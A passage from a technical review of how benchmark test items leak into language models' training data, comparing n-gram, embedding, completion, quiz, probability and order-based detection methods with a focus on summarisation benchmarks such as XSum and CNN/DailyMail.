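All four effects are statistically significant. They hardly changed when Singh reworded the tasks, and remained between 2.8 and 5.6 points when he renamed the fields and functions. Rewording removed the benefit on MATH, but in LeakScale the code name stayed the same, so the cue the model needed was still there.

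The larger model gained more than the smaller one on SQL but less on Python, so model size had no consistent effect. The comparison doesn't isolate model size, because Singh varied the temperature and the strength of fine-tuning across combinations of model and program type. These settings also affect how much accuracy rises, and with different ones, 64 exposures to an answer might well have raised it by more than 3 to 11 points.

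A model can work out most of a CNN/DailyMail summary from the article, so a leak can add less there than in LeakScale. XSum is a partial exception, because its references often contain details that are missing from the rest of the article. A leaked XSum reference should therefore help more than a leaked CNN/DailyMail one, but GPT-2 Large gained only 0.10 points from the early leak, and it gained less from fine-tuning on the test set than it did on CNN/DailyMail. Either the model was too small to store such details, or ROUGE-1 gives too little weight to a few correct names for the gain to show.

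## Searching training data for benchmark text

Leak experiments measure how test items in the training data can affect a score, but they don't show whether a particular model's training data contain any. Anyone with the data can look for them, usually by searching for n-grams shared with the benchmark. This method finds verbatim copies well but is poor at finding rewritten ones, and developers have rarely used it on summarisation benchmarks.

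### The n-gram procedure

A typical search goes like this:

1. Normalise the test items and the training data, for example by putting everything in lower case and deleting punctuation.
2. Cut each test item into n-grams. An item of $L$ words has $L-n+1$ of them.
3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the training data.
4. Mark an item as "dirty" if the share of its n-grams that occur in the training data is above a threshold. The remaining items are the clean subset.
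5. Score the model on all items and on the clean subset, and compare.

If $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in test item $x$ and $T_n$ is the set of n-grams in the training data, the matched share is

$$
m(x)=\frac{|G_n(x)\cap T_n|}{|G_n(x)|},
$$

and $x$ is dirty if $m(x)>\theta$, where $\theta$ is the threshold.

For GPT-3, OpenAI set $\theta$ to zero, so a single shared n-gram was enough to mark an item as dirty. It chose $n$ for each benchmark based on the length of its shortest items, but kept it between 8 and 13 words for ordinary text. Shorter n-grams produced too many chance matches, and longer ones made the search too slow. OpenAI searched the whole training corpus, but GPT-3 was trained on only 40% of the filtered web crawl in it, so some dirty items matched text that GPT-3 was not trained on.

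FLAN's developers used the same values of $n$ and threshold to search their own model's pretraining corpus, which was almost five times as large. A larger corpus produces more chance matches at the same settings, so the two models' percentages of dirty items aren't directly comparable.

*Tulu 3* (2024) compares three ways of searching instruction-tuning data for benchmark text: matching whole strings, n-grams and embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). N-grams were the most useful. The search covered only the prompts, because developers often use a language model to write new answers to old prompts. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, the Tulu 3 developers excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of the evaluation suite. A 2% limit for the CNN/DailyMail test set would allow up to about 230 articles to overlap with the training data.

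For summarisation data, a search of prompts can find a leaked article, but it misses a summary that appears without its article.

### A small example

Suppose a reference summary reads: "A council has delayed the opening of a new secondary school until 2026 after its builder went bust." It has 18 words, and so eleven 8-grams and six 13-grams. Here are four invented training texts and their matches:

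| Training text | Longest shared run | Matching 8-grams | Matching 13-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| a copy of the original page, including this sentence | 18 words | 11 of 11 | 6 of 6 |
| "The council has delayed the opening of a new secondary school in the town because the builder has collapsed." | 10 words | 3 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| "A council has delayed the opening of a new library until spring." | 9 words | 2 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
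| "Pupils must wait until 2026 for their new secondary school because the firm building it has collapsed." | 3 words | 0 of 11 | 0 of 6 |

With $n=8$ and OpenAI's threshold of zero, the item counts as dirty because of the library story, although that story is about a different event. Raising the threshold to 50% avoids this, but also excludes the report from the same town. The sentence about pupils contains nearly all the information in the reference, but doesn't match at either setting.

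Small edits can also prevent long n-grams from matching. XSum's references average about 23 words, and a reference of that length contains eleven 13-grams. All eleven include the 11th, 12th and 13th words, so changing any one of those words removes every match.

### Comparing scores on clean items

Let $d$ be the share of dirty items. If the benchmark's score is an average over items, as ROUGE usually is, then

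$$
S_{\text{all}}-S_{\text{clean}}=d\,(S_{\text{dirty}}-S_{\text{clean}}).
$$

If 5% of XSum's test items had leaked and the model scored 10 points higher on them than on the rest, its score on the full test set would be only half a point above its score on the unleaked items. That half point measures inflation only if the leaked items would otherwise have been as easy as the others.

A gap between a model's score on all benchmark items and its score on the clean ones, those with no match found in the training data, is often poor evidence that overlap inflated the score. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, GPT-3 scored 36.5 on all items and 29.5 on the clean ones, but OpenAI found that the matching training documents contained only the passages, never the questions and answers. FLAN's gap on DROP ran the other way, with 22.4 on all items and 33.0 on the clean ones. Of 9,536 items,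 only 638 were clean for GPT-3 and 61 for FLAN, and subsets this small can easily be unrepresentative.

Translation is closer to summarisation because the model writes a text that is scored against a reference. On a German-to-English test from 2016, GPT-3 scored 47.4 BLEU on dirty items and 40.8 on clean ones. On the Romanian-to-English test from the same year, it scored 40.4 on dirty items and 41.6 on clean ones. GPT-3 may have memorised some of the translations from German, or sentences that recur on the web may be easier to translate, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

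A more basic problem for instruction-tuned models is that comparing scores on clean and dirty items can't detect exposure to the training split, because learning a dataset's style helps on both. T0's XSum score could be 16 points too high, as the comparison with GPT-3 suggested, and its score on clean items would be too high by the same amount.

### Articles, reference summaries and pairs

A summarisation benchmark needs three searches: for the article, for the reference summary, and for both in the same training document. OpenAI's rule treats a test item as a single text, so it would give the item the same label whether only the article had leaked or the summary had leaked too.

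Articles produce far more false matches than summaries because they are longer. A CNN/DailyMail article of average length has about 769 13-grams, while an average XSum reference summary has 11. If each 13-gram independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring elsewhere in the training data, 54% of articles that long would have at least one match, compared with 1% of the summaries.

Matches in news aren't independent, because they tend to come from quotations and agency copy. A 20-word quotation from a minister produces eight matching 13-grams in every other report that uses it. News sites also reprint whole paragraphs from agencies such as Reuters, so a test article can match heavily even if neither that article nor its summary was in the training data.

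A search can reduce false matches by ignoring n-grams that occur in many documents. When OpenAI tried to remove benchmark text before training GPT-3, it ignored 13-grams that matched more than ten training documents, since most were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. For news, this filter would also miss some real leaks. If a dozen sites had reprinted an agency story and the test article was one of the copies, the search would ignore the shared text.

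Many summaries are too short for an 8-gram search. The SAMSum reference "Anita is at Bologna station" has only five words, so it contains no 8-grams. The search would have to look for the whole sentence or match the dialogue instead.

For XSum, a complete copy of the BBC page contains both the article and the reference summary, which is the page's first sentence. Searching for the article alone would find the page but wouldn't confirm that the summary was still there, since a site that reprints the story may have rewritten the opening. Searching for the summary as well, and checking that it comes just before the article, would confirm it. Such pages do get into training data. Google reported overlap between PaLM 2's training data and XSum, XL-Sum and WikiLingua, and both XSum and XL-Sum come from the BBC.

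We can infer little about score inflation from a confirmed match for both an article and its summary. The summary comes before the article on the BBC page, so in ordinary pretraining a model learns to predict the article from the summary, the reverse of the benchmark task. When Palavalli and colleagues put the summary first in leaked examples, training on them raised GPT-2 Large's ROUGE-1 on XSum by about one point more than training on similar data did.

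### CNN and Daily Mail summaries inside ReCoRD

Checking a mixture's list of datasets for "CNN/DailyMail" can miss copies of that benchmark's articles, because other datasets reuse them. One is ReCoRD, a reading comprehension dataset that is also in Flan. In each item, the model reads a passage and fills in the name missing from a statement about it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) built each passage in *ReCoRD* from the first few paragraphs of a CNN or Daily Mail article and the bullet points its editors published with it. One passage reports a lawsuit over the Led Zeppelin song "Stairway to Heaven" and ends with three bullet points, including "Suit claims similarities between two songs". CNN/DailyMail uses these bullet points as reference summaries, so ReCoRD's passages contain both the opening of an article and its reference summary.

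All 65,709 of ReCoRD's training passages come from the articles Hermann and colleagues collected, which became the CNN/DailyMail summarisation benchmark. ReCoRD sampled 148,000 of those articles. If the sample was drawn evenly from all periods and later filtering didn't favour any, about 3.7% of the training passages should come from CNN/DailyMail's test articles, or roughly 2,400 articles, a fifth of the test set. FLAN's limit of 30,000 training examples per dataset would reduce this to at most about 1,100. If the sample came only from the training period, the number would be zero. Comparing the passages with the test articles would show the actual number.

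ReCoRD addresses leakage, but only for its own benchmark. Anyone could download the old articles, so 70% of the items in its development and test sets come from 22,000 newly collected ones.

An n-gram search could easily miss these summaries. The three bullet points about the lawsuit have six, eight and seven words, so none contains a 13-gram. Joined together, they contain nine 13-grams, but all nine cross from one bullet point to the next, so a marker word between the bullet points would stop any of them from matching. Searching for the start of the article is more reliable.

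The effect on summarisation scores is probably small. In instruction tuning, the loss usually covers only the answer, which in ReCoRD is a name, so the model has the bullet points as input but isn't trained to produce them. When developers add Flan to pretraining data, as OLMo 2's did, the model is trained to produce the bullet points too, because the pretraining loss normally covers every token, including the prompts.

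Hermann and colleagues' original reading comprehension dataset would leak more summaries into any mixture that included it. It has over a million training examples, made by pairing articles with their bullet points (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*).

ReCoRD also provides indirect evidence about whether GPT-3 was trained on summarisation test articles. OpenAI found that 6,110 of the 10,000 development items shared a 13-gram with GPT-3's training data. These items consist of CNN and Daily Mail text, so the training data probably contained many pages from the two sites, perhaps including some from the summarisation test set. However, most of the items come from the newer articles, and quotations and agency copy must account for some of the matches. GPT-3 answered 90.3% of the items with a match correctly and 88.2% of the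 rest. With this many items, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but questions about widely reported stories may also be easier to answer.

### Audits of instruction data

Several groups have searched instruction-tuning data, but almost always for other kinds of benchmark. The largest of these searches, in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, covered 6,072,160 examples from 309 tasks. The researchers compared them with six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following:

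| Benchmark | Test items | Exact copies | Items sharing a 13-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 0 | 30 (0.5%) |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| IFEval | 541 | 0 | 5 (0.9%) |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1,324 | 0 | 275 (20.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0 | 112 (0.9%) |
| MuSR | 756 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |

The paper treats the 13-gram matches as candidates that still need checking, since mathematical expressions and standard phrasing can produce them. That is reasonable, but for a fifth of the MATH problems it leaves open whether the training data contains them.

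The 309 tasks include CNN/DailyMail, XSum, SAMSum, Newsroom and ReCoRD. None of the six benchmarks tests summarisation, so the absence of exact copies is not evidence of whether the pool contains summarisation test items. The researchers already had the training examples in searchable form, and adding the three test sets, which total about 23,600 items, would have roughly doubled the number of items to look up.

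Tülu 3's data is described as "decontaminated", but its developers checked it against the benchmarks they used during development, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following and safety. They released cleaned versions of five datasets, including one of mathematics problems from which they removed 11.3% of the examples. Flan, from which they used about 90,000 prompts, was not one of the five. Its summarisation data could pass the check untouched, and any exposure to summarisation benchmarks' training splits would remain.

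One search included tests based on summarisation datasets. In *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model called ALIGN on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets to judge whether one text supports another. Their tests included checking whether ALIGN's judgements agreed with human ratings of summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles and SAMSum dialogues.

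Zha and colleagues took up to 1,000 items from each test and used OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 to flag those that overlapped with the training data. They flagged no items in the SAMSum test and 0.4% in each of two tests based on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The highest rate for any summarisation test was 9.3%. Across all their tests, including many unrelated to summarisation, the score on unflagged items was on average only 0.1 points below the score on all items.

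The individual differences are less reliable than that average suggests. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, ALIGN's accuracy was 93.2% on clean items, 91.8% on dirty ones and 91.3% on the full set. Accuracy on a full set can't be lower than on both of its parts, so the full score must include items outside the sample. Sampling may also explain the largest change for a summary test, where leaving out 2.6% of the items raised ALIGN's correlation with human ratings from 38.9 to 45.7.

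In these tests, a model judges summaries rather than writing them. Training on a BBC article doesn't reveal how a person later rated a machine-written summary of it. Zha and colleagues' result supports their own scores, but it can't show that any model's ROUGE score on XSum is unaffected by overlap.

### Finding rewritten copies

To find a copy that shares no long run of words, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

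$$
\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.
$$

For each test item, the search finds the training texts with the highest cosine similarity to it. A language model then classifies each pair by whether the training text reveals the test item.

The judging step matters because texts on the same subject also have similar embeddings. Tülu 3's developers had trouble telling real paraphrases from texts that were merely of the same type. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, measured the problem by searching instruction data for cybersecurity benchmarks in four ways. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark for which they found a match:

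| Training data | Benchmark | Exact | n-gram | Embedding | Embedding, then model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric-500 | 0 | 0 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca | CyberMetric-500 | 0 | 0 | 33.2 | 2.2 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-MCQA | 33.4 | 32.0 | 13.5 | 10.2 |

Embeddings alone suggested that Tülu 3's data gave away 140 of CyberMetric's 500 questions, but the judge accepted only three of them.

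Primus-Reasoning is useful for checking search methods because it was built from CTIBench tasks and is therefore known to overlap with them. On CTIBench-MCQA, exact matching found 33.4% of the items and embedding search found 13.5%, so at least 19.9% of the items had exact copies that embedding search missed at the chosen settings. On CTIBench-RCM, the judge's final figure is also lower than the exact-match figure. Embedding search should therefore supplement n-gram matching, not replace it.

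News would probably cause many false alarms too, because several outlets cover the same court case and a newspaper may run a dozen stories about it. A judge would need instructions on whether another outlet's report counts as a copy, which depends on the definition of contamination. Palavalli and colleagues' definition includes a different summary of the same document, and arguably a second report that leads with the same facts.

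### How common rewritten copies are, and what they do

In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe the largest search so far for rewritten test items. They call training on such items "soft contamination". They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, comprising 1% of Olmo 3's base training data and all of its instruction-tuning data, and used two Gemini models as judges. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge was mostly right but made some mistakes on programming problems that contained a test problem as one part.

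They found at least one equivalent training text for every problem in MBPP and for 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution stores the remaining items in a stack, while the training text uses a function that calls itself. The two programs do the same job, but an n-gram search would probably not match them.

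Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and many programmers have written their own solution, so an equivalent in the training data doesn't mean that anyone copied MBPP. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent. Spiesberger and colleagues found no equivalents for MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about invented stories. They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of 70% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles.

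To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or rewritten copies of half of a benchmark's items, with worked answers from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the simplest kind of rewriting for MuSR and ZebraLogic:

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: same half | Exact copies: other half | Rewritten copies: same half | Rewritten copies: other half |
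|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, rewritten copies helped as much as exact ones, and they helped just as much on items the model hadn't trained on in any form. On ZebraLogic, rewritten copies made little difference. On MBPP, they raised scores by 7 to 9 points on both halves of the benchmark, while exact copies helped mainly with the items they copied. So rewritten copies don't always inflate scores as much as exact ones.

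Olmo 3 improved just as much on the other half of MuSR, so most of its gain came from learning how to answer this type of question. In a summarisation benchmark, the corresponding gain comes from training on the benchmark's training split. Testing on a clean subset would not detect this gain, for the same reason that it does not detect the effect of T0's training on XSum.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller amount of benchmark data, which they describe as realistic. They fine-tuned three base models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 replaced by rewritten MuSR items. Models trained on the second set scored 13 to 17 points higher on the original versions of the rewritten items and 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR items.

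The effect is convincing, but the experiment used a higher rate of equivalents than is likely for news articles. Each test item had four equivalents per 10,000 training examples. The researchers estimated this rate from MBPP and then applied it to MuSR, which had no natural equivalents. At that rate, Flan's 15 million examples would include 6,000 rewritten versions of each BBC article, when a few dozen would be a lot for most stories.

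Rewritten copies should also affect ROUGE scores less than scores on tests with correct answers. A working program gets full marks however it is written, but a summary that gives the same facts in other words loses most of its ROUGE points. When Palavalli and colleagues leaked rewritten summaries to GPT-2 Large, its ROUGE-1 score differed from the control's by at most 0.15 points. If people or model judges score summaries for content instead, having trained on the facts could help a model more, especially on XSum.

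## Testing a model when its training data are not public

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Outsiders can still test a model on benchmark items and look for signs that it was trained on them. Some tests use only the model's output (black-box tests). Others need the probabilities it assigns to tokens (grey-box tests), which commercial services increasingly withhold. Most of these tests look for memorised items, so they are better at finding test-item leakage than training-split exposure.

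### Guided completion

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave models the start of a benchmark item and compared the continuation with the original:

1. Pick ten items at random from one split of a dataset.
2. Cut each item at a random point.
3. Name the dataset and the split, give the model the opening part, and ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset.
4. Repeat this with an instruction that names neither the dataset nor the split.
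5. Compare both continuations with the original, using ROUGE-L and BLEURT, a model-based measure of similarity in meaning.

They tried two rules for deciding whether the split is contaminated. Under the overlap rule, the split counts as contaminated if naming the dataset brings the continuations significantly closer to the originals on average. Under the matching rule, which uses only the continuations from step 3, it counts as contaminated if GPT-4 classifies at least one as an exact match or at least two as near-exact matches.

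One XSum test summary begins "Premier Inn has announced it is investing £35m". Here are three possible continuations, of which only the top one is the original:

| Continuation | ROUGE-L | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| in opening three new hotels and revamping two others in Edinburgh | 1.00 | exact match |
| in opening three new hotels and renovating two others in Edinburgh | 0.91 | near-exact match |
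| in three new hotels in Scotland, creating 200 jobs | 0.50 | no match |

A model could guess the continuation about Scotland from general knowledge of hotel companies and business news, and it still scores 0.50.

A model that has learned the length and style of XSum summaries, perhaps from the training split, can imitate them when the instruction names the dataset, which could raise its ROUGE-L even on items that were not in its training data. This is an exception to Golchin and Surdeanu's argument that only contamination can explain an advantage from naming the dataset, since nothing else differs between the two instructions. If the training data instead included the summary from the BBC's own page, the name may not help at all, because the page doesn't mention XSum. The matching rule is less vulnerable to both problems.

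In 2023, Golchin and Surdeanu tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two splits of each of seven datasets. They found evidence that GPT-4 had trained on test data from XSum, AG News and WNLI, a small inference dataset. They also tested SAMSum but did not name it among the contaminated datasets. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on items from an XSum split that their method had found clean, and the model reproduced at least one of those items exactly. This confirms that the method can detect a recent leak in fine-tuning data, but not that it can detect a single copy in pretraining data.

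The matching rule agreed with human experts 92% to 100% of the time. The experts didn't have access to OpenAI's training data either, so the figure measures how well GPT-4 recognises a match, not how often the rule is right about whether a model was trained on the data.

Ten items is also a small sample. If a model can reproduce a share $q$ of a split exactly, the chance of at least one exact match is

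$$
P(\text{match})=1-(1-q)^{10}.
$$

If a test samples ten items, the chance of finding at least one that the model can reproduce is 10% if it can reproduce 1% of the dataset, 40% for 5% and 89% for 20%. Such a test could therefore easily miss a leak of several hundred XSum test articles. A positive result shows that something leaked, but not how much. SAMSum circulates as a complete dataset, so one reproduced item suggests that the rest leaked too. This inference is much weaker for XSum, because its summaries can enter training data one BBC page at a time.

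Running the test on the training split could in principle reveal that a model was trained on it, but the test could easily come back negative even for a model whose developers openly trained it on XSum. FLAN's mixture included at most about 15% of XSum's training articles, so a random ten would include only one or two of them, and a model trained on the mixture probably saw those no more than once.

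### A multiple-choice quiz

A commercial model may refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and it may recognise a sentence it can't recite. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, therefore asked models to pick out the original wording from a list. For each of 100 items, GPT-4 wrote four versions with some words replaced by synonyms. In one summary, "investing" became "allocating" and "revamping" became "renovate". The model under test chose by letter from the original summary, three altered versions and "none of the provided options". The paper presents this item as one GPT-4 got right, although the caption gives the letter of an altered version.

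Models tend to favour certain letters, so Golchin and Surdeanu began with a quiz in which all four summaries were altered versions. Any letter that the model chose for fewer than 20 of the 100 questions counted as non-preferred. They then put the originals at each non-preferred position in turn and took the highest score as the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

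$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},
$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model chose that letter when it marked the original, and $p_e$ is how often it chose the same letter when every version was altered. If a model picks B for 10% of the altered-only questions and for 55% when B is the original, the estimate is 50% to 55%.

The quiz depends on a model having no reason to prefer the original unless it has seen it. But replacing a journalist's words with synonyms often makes a sentence slightly awkward, so a model could prefer the original just because it reads better. The altered-only quiz can't correct for this because it contains no originals. A good control would be the same quiz on BBC opening sentences published after the model's training data ended. Taking the highest of several scores also raises the estimate slightly, since each score is based on only 100 questions.

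Golchin and Surdeanu found much more contamination with the quiz than with guided completion. The quiz may be more sensitive, more prone to false positives, or both. Even a correct positive result on XSum shows only that the model saw the summary, because the quiz doesn't include the article. In Palavalli and colleagues' experiment, leaking summaries without articles did little to raise ROUGE scores.

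### Token probabilities

Access to token probabilities makes it possible to test for exposure without asking the model to recite anything. The simplest method is to calculate the model's loss on a text and treat a low loss as a sign that it has seen the text. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. If $M$ is the $K$% of tokens in text $x$ with the lowest probabilities, the score is

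$$
\text{Min-}K\%(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).
$$

The idea is that even an easy text contains a few surprising tokens, unless the model has seen it before. In the hotel summary, these might come from "£35m" and "revamping". With $K=20$, the score for an XSum reference of average length would depend on only about five tokens, so it would be very noisy for a single summary.

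Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, compared several methods on 11 base models with known pretraining data. They also fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 datasets, four selections per model. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen seen dataset above a randomly chosen unseen one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Needs token probabilities? | AUC, pretraining data | AUC, fine-tuning data |
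|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | yes | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% | yes | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| zlib (loss relative to how well the text compresses) | yes | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| CoDeC (change in probabilities when related texts precede the item) | yes | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | no | 0.952 | 0.858 |

Min-K% was barely better than guessing on pretraining data but did well on fine-tuning data, which the model had seen recently and in concentrated form. Instruction tuning is also fine-tuning, but a mixture like Flan covers many more datasets, so Min-K% would probably do less well on it.

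A low loss on XSum's test references is also ambiguous, because a model trained on the training split will find all XSum references easier to predict. Comparing the loss on the training and test splits helps, since Narayan and colleagues divided XSum at random. If the model trained only on the training split, its loss should be lower there than on the test split. If the losses are equal, it probably trained on both splits or neither, or too lightly to tell. The comparison doesn't work as well for CNN/DailyMail, which is split by date. Lau and colleagues warn that even the two parts of a random split share so many phrases that it is hard to separate memorised text from text a model can predict anyway.

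### The order of the test set

A published test set has a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. A model has no reason to prefer that order unless it has trained on the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in 2024. In its basic form, the tester joins the test items in their published order, calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence, and repeats this for $m$ random orders. If $r$ of the shuffled sequences are at least as probable as the published one, then

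$$
p=\frac{1+r}{1+m}.
$$

With 99 shuffles, all less probable than the published order, $p$ is 0.01.

A positive result is strong evidence of leakage. Every shuffled sequence contains the same texts, so neither their difficulty nor the model's familiarity with their style can explain a preference for the published order. Training on XSum's training split wouldn't make a model prefer the published order of the test split.

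A negative result from an order-based test is weak evidence that a summarisation benchmark was absent from the training data. FLAN's software drew examples at random from all its datasets, so a test set included in such a mixture by mistake would lose its order. BBC pages in a web crawl don't follow XSum's order. CNN/DailyMail articles are long, so a model trained on short blocks of text may rarely see two neighbouring items together, even if the file is in order.

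### Checks in recent summarisation papers

Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, summarised novels, films and television episodes with a system built on Mistral Large, whose training data are not public. To check for contamination, they had Mistral Large summarise the test documents from an instruction alone, and counted how many n-grams its summaries shared with the references:

| Run of words | BookSum | MovieSum | MENSA | SummScreenFD |
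|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00% | 1.82% | 1.92% | 0.66% |
| 6 | 0.46% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| 8 | 0.15% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Kim and Kim conclude that contamination is negligible and that the model hasn't memorised the references. The figures are good evidence that it doesn't recite them, but a model can learn from references without reciting them. GPT-2 Large did not come close to reciting the references even after Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned it on the CNN/DailyMail test set. The check also doesn't compare the model's overlap with that of an uncontaminated model on the same documents, so we can't tell whether 2% is normal.

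It is even less informative about whether a model was trained on a dataset's training split. A model can learn a dataset's style, as T0 did with XSum, without memorising a long run of words from any test reference.

High overlap would also be hard to interpret. CNN/DailyMail references stay close to the articles' wording, so a model that copies sentences from an article could share many 4-grams with the reference without having seen that reference in training.

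BookSum includes the novel *Sense and Sensibility*, and Mistral Large was very likely trained on summaries of it from study guides and encyclopedias. Those summaries count as contamination under Palavalli and colleagues' definition, but they may not share any long phrases with BookSum's reference summary.

Wang and colleagues used guided completion to choose test items for their multilingual study. They scored each candidate for six models, including GPT-4o and one model from each of the open families they tested. They then drew the test set at random from the items that passed. Some language pairs had too few of these (one dataset had only about 300 French articles with Chinese summaries), so they also included some flagged items, which make up less than 1% of the 14,150 items in the test set.

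This procedure is more careful than the one most summarisation papers follow, but the score is unreliable for single items. Golchin and Surdeanu's rule flags an item if naming the dataset brings the model's continuation closer to the original on either ROUGE-L or BLEURT. An item the model hasn't seen should be flagged at least half the time by chance. If the six models' results were independent, fewer than 1 in 64 clean items would go unflagged by all six. The rule was meant for averages over a sample, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they required a larger difference.

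Their results also show that a clean test set is weak evidence of whether a model has seen the training split. Tuning on the same datasets raised Vicuna's ROUGE-1 score by 15 points on this screened test set.

### What a positive result can prove

Each of these tests depends on an assumption about how a model responds to text it has seen in training. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey by Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, evaluates the assumptions behind such methods.

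Zhang, Das and colleagues raised a more basic objection in a 2025 position paper, arguing that membership inference can't prove that a model trained on particular data. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A positive result can be treated as proof only if we know how often the test would give the same result for a model that hadn't trained on the text. Finding that out would take an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which outsiders almost never have.

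The usual substitute is to compare the text with newer texts that the model can't have seen. But newer texts also differ in their subjects, names and vocabulary. Lau and colleagues measured this problem with a classifier that used only the words in each text, not a language model's output. It separated their seen datasets from their unseen ones with an AUC of 0.718, higher than Loss or Min-K%. A test that seems to detect old BBC articles in a model's training data may therefore be detecting only the articles' age.

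The objection is weaker against the order test, which uses shuffled sequences as its comparison. It is also weaker against word-for-word recitation of a long, unpredictable text, which is very unlikely by chance. Later training can also weaken the signal, although in Lau and colleagues' tests it clearly did so for only one of five base models, OLMo 7B, where the AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.859.

### A black-box audit

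In Lau and colleagues' own method, from November 2026, the auditor gives the model a document up to a chosen position and records whether it predicts the next token correctly. The auditor then repeats the test with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed before the text. If the dataset is new to the model, the extracts usually help by showing it the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the document, they help less and may even disrupt its recall. The method needs neither token probabilities nor recitation.

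The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse:

$$
\text{score}=\frac{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}{(\text{right}\to\text{wrong})+(\text{wrong}\to\text{right})}.
$$

In one patent that the model had seen in training, the extracts corrected 2 wrong predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, for a score of 0.85. In an unseen patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09. Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so Lau and colleagues test up to 16 per document, chosen where the document shares phrases with the extracts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 calls to the model.

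With a threshold set on other models, the method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. It was less accurate for single documents (AUC 0.780).

Differences between datasets don't seem to explain the result. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on GSM8K, on the programming benchmark MBPP, on both, or on neither. The two benchmarks' scores were about the same when the model had trained on both or neither. When it had trained on only one, that benchmark's score was far higher (0.53 against 0.07 for GSM8K, and 0.64 against 0.07 for MBPP).

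The method didn't work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had very probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues, who describe these audits as exploratory, think that strong models already predict common text so well that the extracts change too few predictions.

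They haven't tried the method on a summarisation benchmark, where it would probably detect exposure to the training split as well as leaked test items. A model that has already learned XSum's style would gain little from three more examples of it, even when predicting a test summary it had never seen. A high score from the method on XSum's test split could reveal exposure that recitation tests miss, but it wouldn't show whether any test items had leaked.

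### Base models that write out the test set

Qin, Xie and colleagues, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), tested whether base models would recite test questions without being shown any part of them. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test set.

An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. After solving one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example". This test leaves almost no room for a lucky guess, unlike guided completion, which supplies part of each item.

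WinoGrande is an exception. It consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one can easily produce the other. All four models in the study "leaked" 13% to 14% of it, but Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence.

They tested 20 benchmarks, none of them for summarisation. To estimate how much each score depended on leaked items, they marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the score, which they call the Anti-Hack score. These are the averages over all 20:

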